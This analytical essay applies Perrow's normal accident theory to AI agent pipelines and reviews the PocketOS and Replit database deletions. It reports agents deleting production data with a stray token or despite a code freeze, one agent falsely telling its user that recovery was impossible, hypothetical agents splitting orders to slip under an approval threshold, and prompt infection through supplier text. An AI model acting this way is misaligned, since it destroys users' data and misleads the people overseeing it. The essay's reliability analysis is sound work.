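# Normal accident theory applied to AI agent pipelines: coupling, complexity and how far one fault travels

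## What is a normal accident?

A normal accident, or system accident, happens when several failures, often small ones, interact in a way nobody anticipated, in a system whose parts affect one another too quickly for anyone to intervene. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed the idea after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Normal Accidents* (1984, revised 1999), he argued that the usual engineering remedy of adding warnings and safeguards fails in some systems, because their complexity makes failures inevitable and the additions make them even more complex. He applied the theory to chemical plants, aircraft, hospitals and banking as well as reactors.

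A newer candidate for the theory is software in which AI language models pass work to one another and act on outside systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks from AI, draws on Perrow to explain how organisations fail, but adds the condition that anyone applying the theory to a particular AI deployment must explain the interactions in it. This condition is fair, and the reactor accident shows what such an explanation looks like.

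### Three Mile Island

The plant had two loops of water. The primary loop carried heat from the reactor core to the steam generators, where water in a separate secondary loop turned to steam and drove the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, normally half water and half steam, controlled the pressure in the primary loop. A relief valve on top of the tank opened when the pressure rose too high.

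At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The trigger was probably trivial. According to Ohio University's *Book Review* of Perrow, perhaps a cup of water leaked from seals in the equipment that purifies the secondary water and set off a false control signal. Emergency pumps started, as they should have, but they pumped against valves that maintenance workers had closed two days earlier. A repair tag hanging from a switch covered one of the two lights that would have shown the valves were closed, and nobody discovered the problem for eight minutes.

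The primary loop now had no way to shed its heat. According to TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, pressure in the pressurizer climbed to 2,255 pounds per square inch, 100 above normal, and the relief valve opened. The reactor shut itself down, but its fuel kept giving off heat, as spent fuel does for days. The valve should have closed again when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. A light in the control room showed it as closed because the light registered only that a signal to close had been sent, not the valve's position. The operating company had installed that light after an earlier failure of the same valve.

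The four failures were the false signal, the closed emergency valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light, and all occurred within the first thirteen seconds. Perrow noted in *Accidents, Normal*, a 2001 encyclopedia entry, that three of the four had happened before and that the staff could easily have dealt with any one of them alone.

Together they produced readings that seemed to contradict each other. Steam poured out of the stuck valve and the pressure in the primary loop dropped, so the hot water around the core began to boil. Pockets of steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, and its level rose while the core was losing coolant. No instrument measured the water in the reactor vessel itself. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the vessel was always full in normal operation, so the staff judged its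 water level by the level in the pressurizer.

Meanwhile, high-pressure pumps had begun to force emergency water into the loop. The operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, since a full tank has no cushion of steam to absorb shocks in the pipes. When they saw the level rising, they cut back the emergency water. Then the main coolant pumps started to vibrate, and the operators turned those off too. Both steps would have been right if the plant had been in the state they believed it was in, but both helped to uncover the core. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out about a third of the coolant. More than half of the core melted, and Perrow credits someone who arrived in the control room about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest. Little radioactivity was released. The NRC estimates that the two million people nearby received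 an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) draws on the testimony to give several reasons why nobody saw what was wrong sooner. So many alarms were sounding that the operators had to switch some off, and the computer printout ran up to an hour and a half behind events. At one point the operators read a temperature of 230 degrees from a display, but the delayed printout showed a far more alarming 285. Perrow suspects that they misread the display because the higher figure did not fit what they thought was happening. Later, hydrogen from the damaged fuel exploded inside the containment building, causing a sharp, brief spike in pressure. The staff attributed the spike to a faulty instrument, which was a reasonable guess because other instruments really were failing.

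The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that equipment failures started the accident but that poorly trained staff made it far worse. Perrow replied that the operators had to decide about the emergency water before anyone could know which choice was wrong. That seems a fair defense of the people on shift, but it is less convincing as a defense of the industry. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. The plant was running at nine percent of capacity, and they found the valve before it caused any damage. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer then wrote a memo urging a warning to other plants. It circulated inside the company for months, and customers received it only after Three Mile Island. Perrow answers that such warnings stand out only in hindsight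 among the some 2,000 safety reports the regulator received each year.

### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Perrow's theory rests on two properties of systems. *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), a reader's collection of passages from the revised edition, includes the definitions. Interactive complexity is the tendency of failures to interact in ways the designers did not anticipate, and Perrow calls it "a characteristic of a system, not a part or an operator". An interaction is complex if the people present cannot see or understand it at once, and if it was either unplanned or planned but so rare that people have forgotten it. The opposite is a linear interaction, which is either part of the expected sequence of work or easy to see. For example, a crane operator can see that a load is about to drop on a boiler, so that interaction is linear even though it is dangerous.

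In Perrow's sense, a system is complex if its parts can affect each other outside the planned order of work. This has little to do with size or sophistication: he counts the manufacture of fighter aircraft as linear and a university as complex. Sometimes parts can affect each other just because they are close together. The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* grazed a sunken wreck near New Orleans, and the gash happened to fall where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked past a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. The tank and the engine had no working connection that would have led anyone to expect this.

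Perrow's list of features, slightly reworded, runs as follows.

| Complex systems | Linear systems |
|---|---|
| Unrelated parts sit close together | Parts are spread out |
| One part serves several others, so its failure hits all of them (a common-mode connection) | Each connection serves one purpose |
| Subsystems are interconnected | Subsystems are separate |
| Few substitutes for people or materials | Substitutes are easy to find |
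| Many feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| Controls are numerous and affect each other | Each control does one thing |
| Operators infer the state from indirect readings | Operators observe the state directly |
| Limited understanding of the process | Good understanding of the process |

The water level at Three Mile Island belongs in the second-to-last row: the operators inferred it, and inferred it wrongly.

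Tight coupling concerns what happens next. HiddenCove's *When Accidents Are Normal* quotes the short definition from the book, that there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items". A disturbance in one part then reaches the next before anyone can isolate it. Perrow lists these features:

| Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|
| The process cannot wait | Delays are possible |
| The order of steps is fixed | The order can change |
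| One route leads to the goal | Other routes exist |
| Little slack in supplies, equipment or staff | Slack is available |
| Buffers and backups exist only where designers put them | People can improvise buffers and backups |
| Substitutes are few and planned in advance | Substitutes turn up as needed |

Time is the easiest of these to measure. In the design used at Three Mile Island, the steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes. Perrow's article gives 15 minutes for one rival design and 30 for another, so their operators would have much more time to work out what had gone wrong. Loose coupling has a drawback too, because designers who count on improvisation often leave out even obvious safety devices.

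Complexity and coupling both come in degrees, and even the most complex systems consist mainly of linear interactions. Ohio University's review suggests that systems prone to normal accidents may be about 90 percent linear, compared with 99 percent for other systems.

### The chart

Perrow plotted systems on a chart where interactions run from linear on the left to complex on the right, and coupling runs from loose at the bottom to tight at the top.

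On Perrow's chart, a dam is at the top left because it is tightly coupled and linear. When part of it gives way, people understand what is happening but can't confine the damage to that part. The post office is at the bottom left, loosely coupled and linear. A broken sorting machine is easy to diagnose, and the letters can wait. A university is at the bottom right, loosely coupled and complex. Its departments, committees and students affect each other in ways no one planned, but a colleague can take an absent teacher's class, and a dean can delay or withdraw a bad decision. Perrow expected normal accidents at the top right, where he put the nuclear plant, because failures there interact unexpectedly and there is no time to find out how.

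Perrow chose the positions on the chart by his own judgement, although the encyclopedia entry cites a later study that measured both properties in chemical plants and supported the theory. The critique *Beyond Normal Accidents* argues that tightly coupled design itself leads to interactive complexity, which would make the two axes less independent than they appear on the chart.

A system's coupling can also change. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes kept aircraft apart. A system can also be tightly coupled internally but only loosely coupled to its neighbours. Perrow used this to explain why the computer failures of the year 2000 stayed local. Some cash machines and power plants failed, but the failures did not combine.

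### What counts as an accident, and what makes it normal

Perrow sorts damage by how far up the system it reaches. A single valve is a part. Parts that work together form a unit, such as a steam generator, and units form a subsystem, such as the secondary cooling loop. A plant has perhaps one or two dozen subsystems. A disruption that stays within a part or a unit is an incident, even if the operators have to stop the plant. Perrow calls it an accident only when it damages a subsystem or the whole plant.

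Accidents then fall into two types, depending on how the failures unfolded. In a component failure accident, they follow one another "in an anticipated sequence". For example, a pump breaks and the tank behind it overflows, which anyone with the plans could have predicted. In a system accident, or normal accident, several failures interact in a way that neither the designers nor properly trained operators anticipated or could follow. In his 1981 article, Perrow allows for these failures to have a single source, provided that it leads to events nobody foresaw.

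Component failures are much more common than system accidents. US nuclear plants filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year, according to Ohio University's review. Perrow estimated that a tenth of them described accidents and that perhaps 5 to 10 percent of those were system accidents, or about 15 to 30 a year.

The number of victims does not determine whether an accident is normal. The gas leak at Bhopal in 1984 killed thousands of people, and Perrow classed it as avoidable, the result of large mistakes by designers, managers and workers. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) said the same of Chernobyl and Fukushima, and described a normal accident as one in which "everyone tries very hard to play safe" and the failures still interact and cascade. Three Mile Island fits that description poorly. Perrow had written that people at all levels of the company did not seem to have tried very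 hard, and the plant had taken three backup pumps out of service in breach of federal rules. He still called it a normal accident because he believed that a careful company would sooner or later have had such an accident too.

"Normal" refers to that belief. It describes a built-in property of the system, not how often accidents happen. In the book, Perrow writes, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." He did not always separate the two meanings. The 1981 article called normal accidents "infrequent, but far from rare" and forecast about sixteen more serious nuclear accidents or near accidents within five years, while the encyclopedia entry twenty years later described them as inevitable but rare. The later version is more cautious and harder to test, since a long period without accidents does not refute it.

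### Who should be in charge?

Perrow doubted that good management could make up for a system being both complex and tightly coupled, because he thought the two properties call for opposite kinds of management.

Tightly coupled systems need central control because events move fast and in a fixed order, only the top of the organisation has a view of the whole, and there is no time for local experiments. Everyone has to follow procedures worked out in advance. Complex systems need local control because the people closest to the equipment are the only ones with a chance of making sense of an unexpected interaction, and they need the freedom to depart from the procedure when it does not fit. A dam can do well with central control and a university with local control. A nuclear plant needs both at once, which Perrow considered difficult and perhaps impossible. Managers tend to choose central control,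 and Perrow saw no clear solution short of a massive redesign that would make the system less efficient.

After the Three Mile Island accident, experts gave operators new instructions to keep the emergency water running. Several months later, operators at another plant followed them. This proved dangerous, so the experts went back to something close to the old instructions. A central rule could not cover both cases, but operators using their own judgement would first have had to know which kind of accident they were in.

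### The parts of an agent pipeline

A language model on its own only turns text into text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop until the task is finished. In each round, the model chooses an action, the program carries it out, and the result goes into the model's next input. The model acts through tools, which are functions it can call, such as a web search, a database query or an outgoing email. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that assembles its input, runs the tool calls and handles errors.

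An agent pipeline joins several agents, tools and data stores so that the output of one becomes the input of another. Many pipelines have an orchestrator, an agent that divides up the task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. The pipeline's topology is the pattern of which parts receive output from which others. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a star, everything goes through a central agent, usually the orchestrator. In a full mesh, every agent exchanges messages with every other. With five agents, a chain or a star has four links and a full mesh has ten.

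Perrow's tight coupling is about time, buffers and alternative routes, but not all writers on AI use "coupling" this way. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that "strong coupling" between agents may amplify errors, and it uses the phrase for agents that are too similar as well as too close. In Perrow's scheme, similarity is nearer to a common-mode connection, because one weakness can disable all the agents that share it.

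For an example, imagine a wholesaler of kitchenware whose suppliers announce price changes by email. Five agents handle each notice in a chain.

| Stage | What the agent does | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | Extracts the product codes, new prices and starting date from the supplier's notice | Yes, nothing has changed yet |
| 2. Update | Writes the new prices into the company's price table | Yes, from a stored copy of the table |
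| 3. Check | Compares the table with the notice, then approves it or sends it back | Yes |
| 4. Publish | Copies the table to the web shop | Partly, since customers may already have ordered |
| 5. Email | Sends the new prices to customers | No, it can only send a correction |

The third agent is a verifier, an agent or program that judges another agent's output. Stages 4 and 5 each contain a commit, the moment when an action takes effect in an outside system.

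Suppose a notice prices a box of glasses at $36 and the reading agent drops a digit. The slip is the fault. The resulting $3 in the price table is an error, meaning a wrong state produced by a fault. If the shop sells boxes at $3, that is a failure, because the pipeline has not done what the company built it to do. The reach of the fault is the number of agents, stages or outside systems that take up its effects. The reach is short if the checking agent catches the price. Otherwise, it extends through all five stages to the shop and the customers' inboxes. In both cases the effects follow the path the designer laid out, so a bad outcome would be a component failure accident in Perrow's terms.

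Now suppose the reading agent makes no mistake but the supplier does. The first notice lists $3 instead of $36, and a correction arrives while the chain is running. The updating agent enters $36. But the checking agent's harness still holds a copy of the first notice, so the checking agent finds a mismatch and sends the table back. The updating agent changes the price to $3, the check passes, and the shop publishes it. The typing error and the out-of-date copy are each harmless enough alone, but together they make the check reject the right price and approve the wrong one.

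## How tightly coupled and how complex are agent pipelines?

The out-of-date notice did harm because the web shop showed the wrong price before anyone looked at it. A day's wait between the check and the shop would have given someone time to notice that a $36 box was now priced at $3. A pipeline built on language models can include such a wait. Designers largely choose how tightly to couple a pipeline, but much of its complexity comes with the models.

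### Coupling in the price chain

Perrow's first test of coupling is whether the process can be delayed. A reactor's operators have limited time to act even after shutdown. An agent does nothing between steps, so the wholesaler's harness could hold an extracted price for a week without the price changing. Suppliers often announce increases well before they take effect, so there may be time to wait. But companies automate such work partly for speed, and a harness normally passes on each result as soon as it is ready, so the whole chain may take a minute or two. Time matters much more after a commit. Once the shop lists a box at $3, an order may arrive at any minute, and an email can't be recalled more than a few seconds after it is sent.

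Only some of the steps have to follow a fixed order. The checking agent cannot check a table that nobody has updated, but the emails could go out before the shop changes or a day later. A chain written in ordinary code runs the same way every time, while an orchestrator can rearrange the steps as it goes. This makes the coupling looser by Perrow's definition, but it also makes the run harder to predict, so the added complexity may cancel out the benefit of looser coupling.

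Alternative routes have a similar drawback. If the reading agent can't make out a scanned notice, an employee can type in the prices, provided someone has planned for this. Agents can also improvise. An updating agent locked out of the price table might write the new price straight into the web shop, if its permissions allow it. Such improvisation keeps failures small in a university, but here it would bypass the check.

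A buffer could be a queue between two agents, a trial copy of the shop that customers can't see, or a rule that holds any price change of more than 30 percent. That rule would have stopped the $3 box. Designers have to put in every buffer deliberately, which Perrow considers a mark of tight coupling. But adding one may take a few lines of code, whereas a chemical plant would need another tank.

If one company's model goes offline, the harness can send the same requests to a rival's. This substitution works well for an outage but less well for a wrong answer, because rival models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, against a third if they had picked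 among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A buyer who pairs the best models of two rival companies may therefore get less independence than expected. Multiple-choice tests can't show how often two models would misread the same supplier's notice.

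*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a seemingly stronger result, but much of it comes from how the paper measures error. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1 and is the same for all three models. If half the events happened, two forecasters who guessed independently around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 25 points, would already have errors with a correlation of 0.8.

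### Complexity in the price chain

In many pipelines, the most important common-mode connection is the base model, the trained language model that an agent runs on. The five agents in the price chain may differ only in their instructions and tools. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, describes a shared base model as the status quo, because using several models takes resources and gives up the benefits of standardisation. If a supplier quotes $36 for a case of twelve boxes, a reading agent and a checking agent that share a model may both take this as the price of one box, and the error then passes the check.

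*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment pipeline in which 21 agents build portfolios by different methods. It warns that if the agents all share a base model, correlated errors could turn this apparent diversification into "a single hidden bet". However, the agents call conventional programs to construct the portfolios, and different methods give different results whichever model calls them, so correlated errors matter mainly where models judge the portfolios. The wholesaler could also use ordinary code to compare the price table with the extracted figures, although this would not catch a misread notice.

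In a pipeline, pieces of text can sit next to each other much as the oil tank and the pump room did on Perrow's tanker. A model receives both its instructions and its working material as text, so a sentence in the material can act as an instruction. A supplier might write "please disregard all earlier price lists" to a human buyer. If the reading agent passes the line on, the updating agent might delete prices that should have stayed. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) call it prompt infection when one model's output contains a directive and the next model accepts it as valid input.

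Free text can also mean different things to sender and receiver. In an invented example from Reid and colleagues, an agent managing a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger but not ready for a full load. The agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean repaired and tells residents to use power normally, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout. A conventional program would have had to choose a status from a fixed list. Designers can restrict agents' messages in a similar way, for example by making the reading agent fill in separate fields for the product code, price and date. This prevents some misunderstandings, but the price field would still accept $3 when the correct price is $36.

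Some feedback is planned, since the checking agent is supposed to send faulty tables back. An unplanned loop could arise if the reading agent used the price table to interpret unclear notices. A wrong price entered in March could then lead to a wrong reading in April. Reid and colleagues imagine a worse case, in which one agent has to keep goods in stock and another has to limit the money tied up in them. The second agent delays orders, so the first marks them all as critical. The second then requires the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, and the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. A designer might have foreseen that the two goals would conflict, but probably not that the agents would behave this way.

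An agent's message that it has updated forty prices is as indirect as the valve light at Three Mile Island, because the model generated the message and the table may not match it. A program can easily read the table and count the changes, which gives the pipeline a large advantage over the reactor. It is much harder to find out why the model read a notice one way and not another. The model can explain its reading on request, but the explanation is also generated text and may be wrong.

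This limits what testing can establish. Reid and colleagues point out that a model may do well at a hard task and fail at an easier one, and that a small change of wording can alter its answer. The same input can also produce different outputs, because the software picks words partly at random. A new version of the model may change how the whole pipeline behaves. Even if the price chain handles 500 old notices correctly, the wholesaler doesn't know which kind of notice it will get wrong. A valve that has closed 500 times can also stick, but engineers have a good idea of what wears it out.

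### Where software differs from a reactor

An engineer can stop the price chain between two steps and find it in the same state an hour later. The engineer can also copy the instructions, the table and the harness, and run the copy on last month's notices with the shop and the email system disconnected. After a wrong price, the engineer can use the recorded inputs to repeat the faulty step fifty times, changing one thing at a time until the error disappears. Operators at Three Mile Island could not repeat the accident to learn how the pressurizer behaves. Perrow's definition of complexity depends on what people can understand while an interaction is under way, and a pause gives them more time.

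These advantages have limits. Because outputs vary, the fault may not recur when the run is repeated, so investigators need a record of the outputs as well as the inputs. Customers keep ordering while the chain is paused, and restoring the table does not recall an email that has already been sent. Someone also needs a reason to pause the chain. With the out-of-date notice, the final check passed and nothing looked wrong from outside, so no one had a reason to.

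### One pipeline, several places on the chart

Coupling belongs to the link between two parts, and the links in the price chain differ a good deal.

| Link | Time and buffers | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's notice to reading agent | The notice can wait in the inbox | Loose |
| Updating agent to checking agent | The table can go back for correction, and a stored copy exists | Loose |
| Checking agent to web shop | The shop changes right after approval unless the company adds a hold | Tight by default |
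| Web shop to customers' orders | The company can correct the price but must deal with orders already placed | In between |
| Email agent to inboxes | Seconds, with no recall | Tight |

Plotting the whole pipeline as a single dot on Perrow's chart would hide the differences between its parts. The inbox would be at the bottom left with the post office, and the outgoing email near the dam at the top left. The exchange between the updating and checking agents belongs further to the right, since the two agents may be working from different versions of a notice.

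The positions can also change during a run. Suppose a supplier announces at 11:40 p.m. that a new price applies from midnight. Messages in the inbox can normally wait for days, but this one leaves only twenty minutes, and sending a table back for correction three times may use up that time.

Slower changes are harder to notice. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) draws on the idea of practical drift, in which everyday practice gradually departs from written procedure. Parts that were designed to be tightly coupled come to operate more loosely, and people get used to it. They are then unprepared if an emergency requires close coordination again. At the wholesaler, employees might start correcting prices directly in the shop because it is quicker than using the table. This would cause little trouble until the company had to restore the shop from the table,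 which would lack those corrections.

### Earlier applications of the theory to AI

Perrow mentioned software failures in the 2001 encyclopedia entry, in a list of newly recognised risks. Maas (2018) applied the theory to AI at length in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*. Maas argued that many AI systems are opaque, so their operators have to infer what is happening inside, and act too fast for anyone to stop an error. Competition, especially between armed forces, pushes them to act even faster. Maas thought it plausible that many applications of AI were even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation.

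Maas also saw exceptions, such as courts that use an algorithm's output in sentencing, where the slowness of the human organisation keeps the coupling loose and leaves time to spot errors. Because people can configure AI in more ways than a nuclear plant, Maas called it more "flexible" and suggested reducing its coupling or opacity wherever possible. Maas based the argument on the features of AI systems and on past accidents with other technologies, did not measure coupling or complexity, and described the proposed remedies as largely speculative.

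Williams and Yampolskiy turned normal accident theory into a rating scheme. An analyst lists the things an AI system can affect, called targets, and rates the coupling and complexity of each separately. A grid converts the two ratings into an accident risk. When they tried the scheme on the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, they rated its movement a medium risk, because small changes in a room can alter its path in ways the owner does not understand. They rated the cleanliness of the floor a low risk, because dirt builds up slowly and the robot either cleans or it doesn't. The scheme also covers how soon an output takes effect, how well people can observe the system, how often they look and how easily they can correct it. In the price chain, the price table and the customers' inboxes would get very different scores.

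All these scores are judgements. Williams and Yampolskiy estimated the worst damage from the robot's movement at a few hundred dollars, but added a footnote about a similar machine that got tangled in the hair of a person asleep on the floor, who needed paramedics. Their definition of coupling also includes dense connections and feedback loops, which Perrow counted as complexity, so a high coupling score may not mean that there is little time to intervene.

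Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, wrote that AI models were "not tightly coupled" because few systems piped them together, and predicted that this would change. Companies do now join models into pipelines, but a joined system can still have loose links, as the price chain shows. The essay proposes that self-driving cars show a screen asking the user to confirm an operation, which would loosen one such link. It also notes that older translation software worked in separate stages, each with its own checks, while a single neural network has no such places to look for errors. An agent pipeline has separate stages again, which restores some of those places.

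Bianchi and colleagues proposed adding availability and incompleteness to Perrow's two properties. Availability means that almost anyone can obtain and use the models, and incompleteness means that the models work only up to a certain level of accuracy. Neither is about interactions, but both seem relevant to how many accidents happen, because availability increases the number of systems that can fail and incompleteness increases the number of small faults.

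### Accounts from 2025 and 2026

Reid and colleagues describe cascading reliability failures. In their hypothetical example, a forecasting agent at a manufacturer misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units". No other agent questions the figure. A purchasing agent rushes to order materials, a planning agent reorganises the factory, and a logistics agent books trucks and warehouses in three states. The error resembles the missing digit in the price chain, but on a larger scale. It illustrates tight coupling better than complexity, because it travels along the path the designers laid out. The report's other examples are also hypothetical, and are meant to help organisations look for such failures in their own systems.

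Bisconti and colleagues argue that individually safe models can still form an unsafe system because of the pattern of links between agents, the opacity of their messages and the gradual divergence of their goals. They add that supervising agents may share the biases of the agents they supervise, since both use the same kind of model. The measurements they propose alongside their taxonomy include the time an error takes to reach half the agents and the share of outputs whose reasons nobody can reconstruct from the logs. The second would measure Perrow's "limited understanding". They report no values for either, and they call the taxonomy conceptual and preliminary.

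Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, ran experiments in five small simulated workplaces they had built, each with its own rules, permissions and records. In one of them, agents in five customer service roles deal in turn with the same customer, and each may grant compensation up to its own limit. The company also caps the total, so the payments can break the cap even when each is within its limit. The payment ledger shows whether this has happened. The researchers counted a case as an interaction failure only if the record showed where the agents' work met, how this contributed to the breach and which steps proved it. They scored task completion separately, because an agent can settle a customer's complaint and break the cap at the same time.

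Such failures recurred in the experiments. Because software is easy to rerun, the study also had one agent diagnose a recorded failure, another change the workflow, and a third review the change before the simulation ran again. This comes close to the explanation of interactions needed to apply Perrow's theory to an AI deployment. However, the researchers built each workplace around a risk they had already listed, so these risks were anticipated. The results show that locally permitted actions can combine badly, but they don't measure how often this happens in working companies.

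The software engineer Lorin Hochstein expects real surprises to come from operations work, which is keeping software services running and repairing them when they fail. Hochstein argued this in August 2026 in Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, responding to a proposal by Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea that agents should answer alarms first and call a person only when they meet something new.

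Hochstein thinks this will often work. The worry starts from Ashby's law, which says that the more states a control system has to handle, the more complex it must be. Agents are complex enough to deal with many kinds of trouble, but that complexity also makes them hard for people to predict. Sooner or later, a problem will be too difficult for them. Tane assumes that they will then call someone. Hochstein fears that they will attempt repairs and make things worse, so that people arrive late and have to understand both the original problem and everything the agents have done about it, while the agents may still be making changes.

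At the wholesaler, an agent on call might see a rush of orders for $3 glasses and restore yesterday's price table. This would also undo forty correct changes from that morning. The checking agent would report forty mismatches, and the updating agent would start writing the new prices back, perhaps including the $3 price. An employee who logged in then would have trouble telling the original fault from the agents' repairs.

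Hochstein never mentions Perrow, but the scenario of an on-call agent making an outage worse resembles Three Mile Island, where the operators' actions helped to uncover the core. Hochstein supports the scenario mostly by analogy, citing the Air France 447 and Boeing 737 MAX accidents, which involved conventional automation, and a conference talk by OpenAI about agents whose unexpected behaviour led to security incidents at OpenAI and at the AI company Hugging Face. The talk is the closer parallel because it concerned language-model agents that got past security controls in pursuit of their goals. None of this shows how often on-call agents make outages worse. As Hochstein notes, the scenario also requires that the agents have permission to make changes without asking anyone, and the company grants that permission.

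## Are agent failures normal accidents or ordinary component failures?

Hochstein's on-call agent was hypothetical, but agents have deleted real databases, and the people involved in two of these cases published detailed accounts. Perrow's definition suggests three questions to ask about them:

- Were there several failures?
- Did they interact in a way that neither the designers nor trained operators had anticipated?
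- Was the interaction incomprehensible while it was happening?

The most important question is whether anyone anticipated how the failures would interact, because that separates a normal accident from a component failure accident. In *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999*, he writes that the interactions are generally, but "not always", incomprehensible "for some critical period of time". His book opens with an exception. On the morning of a job interview, your coffee pot cracks, you lock your car keys inside, the neighbour's car has a dead generator and the bus drivers are on strike. You understand why you are stuck, but you never expected a coffee pot and a bus strike to have anything to do with each other.

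If a single routine precaution would have stopped an accident, there is less need for normal accident theory to explain it.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the production database that the company's customers relied on. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The main sources are Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post by the company's founder, and Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the response from Railway, which hosted the database.

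According to Crane, the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database. It needed an access token to do this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single command, which within nine seconds deleted the production database and the backups on the same volume.

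Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the people arriving to pick up their cars. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By then, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and its customers were working again with large gaps in their records. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently all of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

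The founder and the hosting company disagree on some important points.

| | Crane's account | Railway's account |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Every token had full access, and nothing warned him of this | Narrower tokens existed, but the setup process did not make the choice obvious |
| Backups | They disappeared with the volume, leaving a copy three months old | The command made them look unavailable, and Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site |
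| Safeguards | The command ran without any confirmation | The dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older interface the agent used deleted at once |

Railway and Crane may both be partly right about the token. Railway's narrower tokens limit access to one workspace, project or environment, but Crane also wanted limits on the type of operation. A token for managing the live site's domains would presumably need access to the live environment, so one of these narrower tokens might still have allowed the deletion.

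Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and that it had violated every principle it was given. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) took this to mean that the AI knew it was breaking its guidelines and went ahead anyway. The reply is weak evidence for that, since the model generated it after the deletion. One of the rules it quoted was about git, a program for tracking versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. The deletion command is much better evidence, because Crane and Railway both published the same one.

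The accident involved several failures. The agent deleted something without being asked, a stray file contained a powerful token, the interface did not delay the deletion, and the backups were lost along with the original. Crane had not anticipated that a token for web domains could be used to delete a database. Perrow describes this kind of surprise in the book, where things that nobody realised could be linked become linked, and the system is "suddenly more tightly coupled than we had realized".

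But Railway had anticipated much of the danger. Its dashboard already delayed deletions, and Crane quotes its documentation as warning that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The deletion was also easy to understand. Crane knew within minutes what had happened, and the lasting uncertainty was about whether the data still existed. This makes PocketOS look mostly like a component failure accident. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to the older interface, which would have prevented the loss whichever token the agent had found.

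### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a platform where people build software by telling an agent what they want. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had been using it for nine days when the agent deleted his production database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 executive records and about as many company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nobody was supposed to change anything, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters.

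Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that an agent in development had deleted production data. He wrote that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible".

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not get the data back because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway, and it worked, according to his post reproduced by LatestLY. The Stack found that Replit's introductory guide already explained that a rollback covers database changes. SaaStr accuses the agent of deception but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which may be enough to explain its false claim.

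The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" after its queries came back empty. Asked to rate the catastrophe, Tom's Hardware reports, it gave a score of 95 out of 100, although the data turned out to be recoverable. The agent was wrong about the rollback, so there is little reason to trust its explanation of its motives, which Lemkin had no way to test.

This was a component failure accident, although several things had gone wrong here too. Replit had built its platform to use one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent ignored it. It was easy to foresee that an agent with access to live data might damage it. In one of his posts, Lemkin recalled the first rule his chief technology officer had taught him: "never, ever, never, ever touch the production database". The false statement about the rollback misled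 him, much as the valve light misled the operators at Three Mile Island, but it came after the deletion, and his posts about the loss and the recovery carry the same date.

Separate databases would have prevented the incident, as SaaStr says, and Replit began introducing them within days. According to Replit's current documentation, an app may use a different database if its owner has added a connection to one, so a user can still bypass the separation by accident.

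### The AWS outage, October 2025

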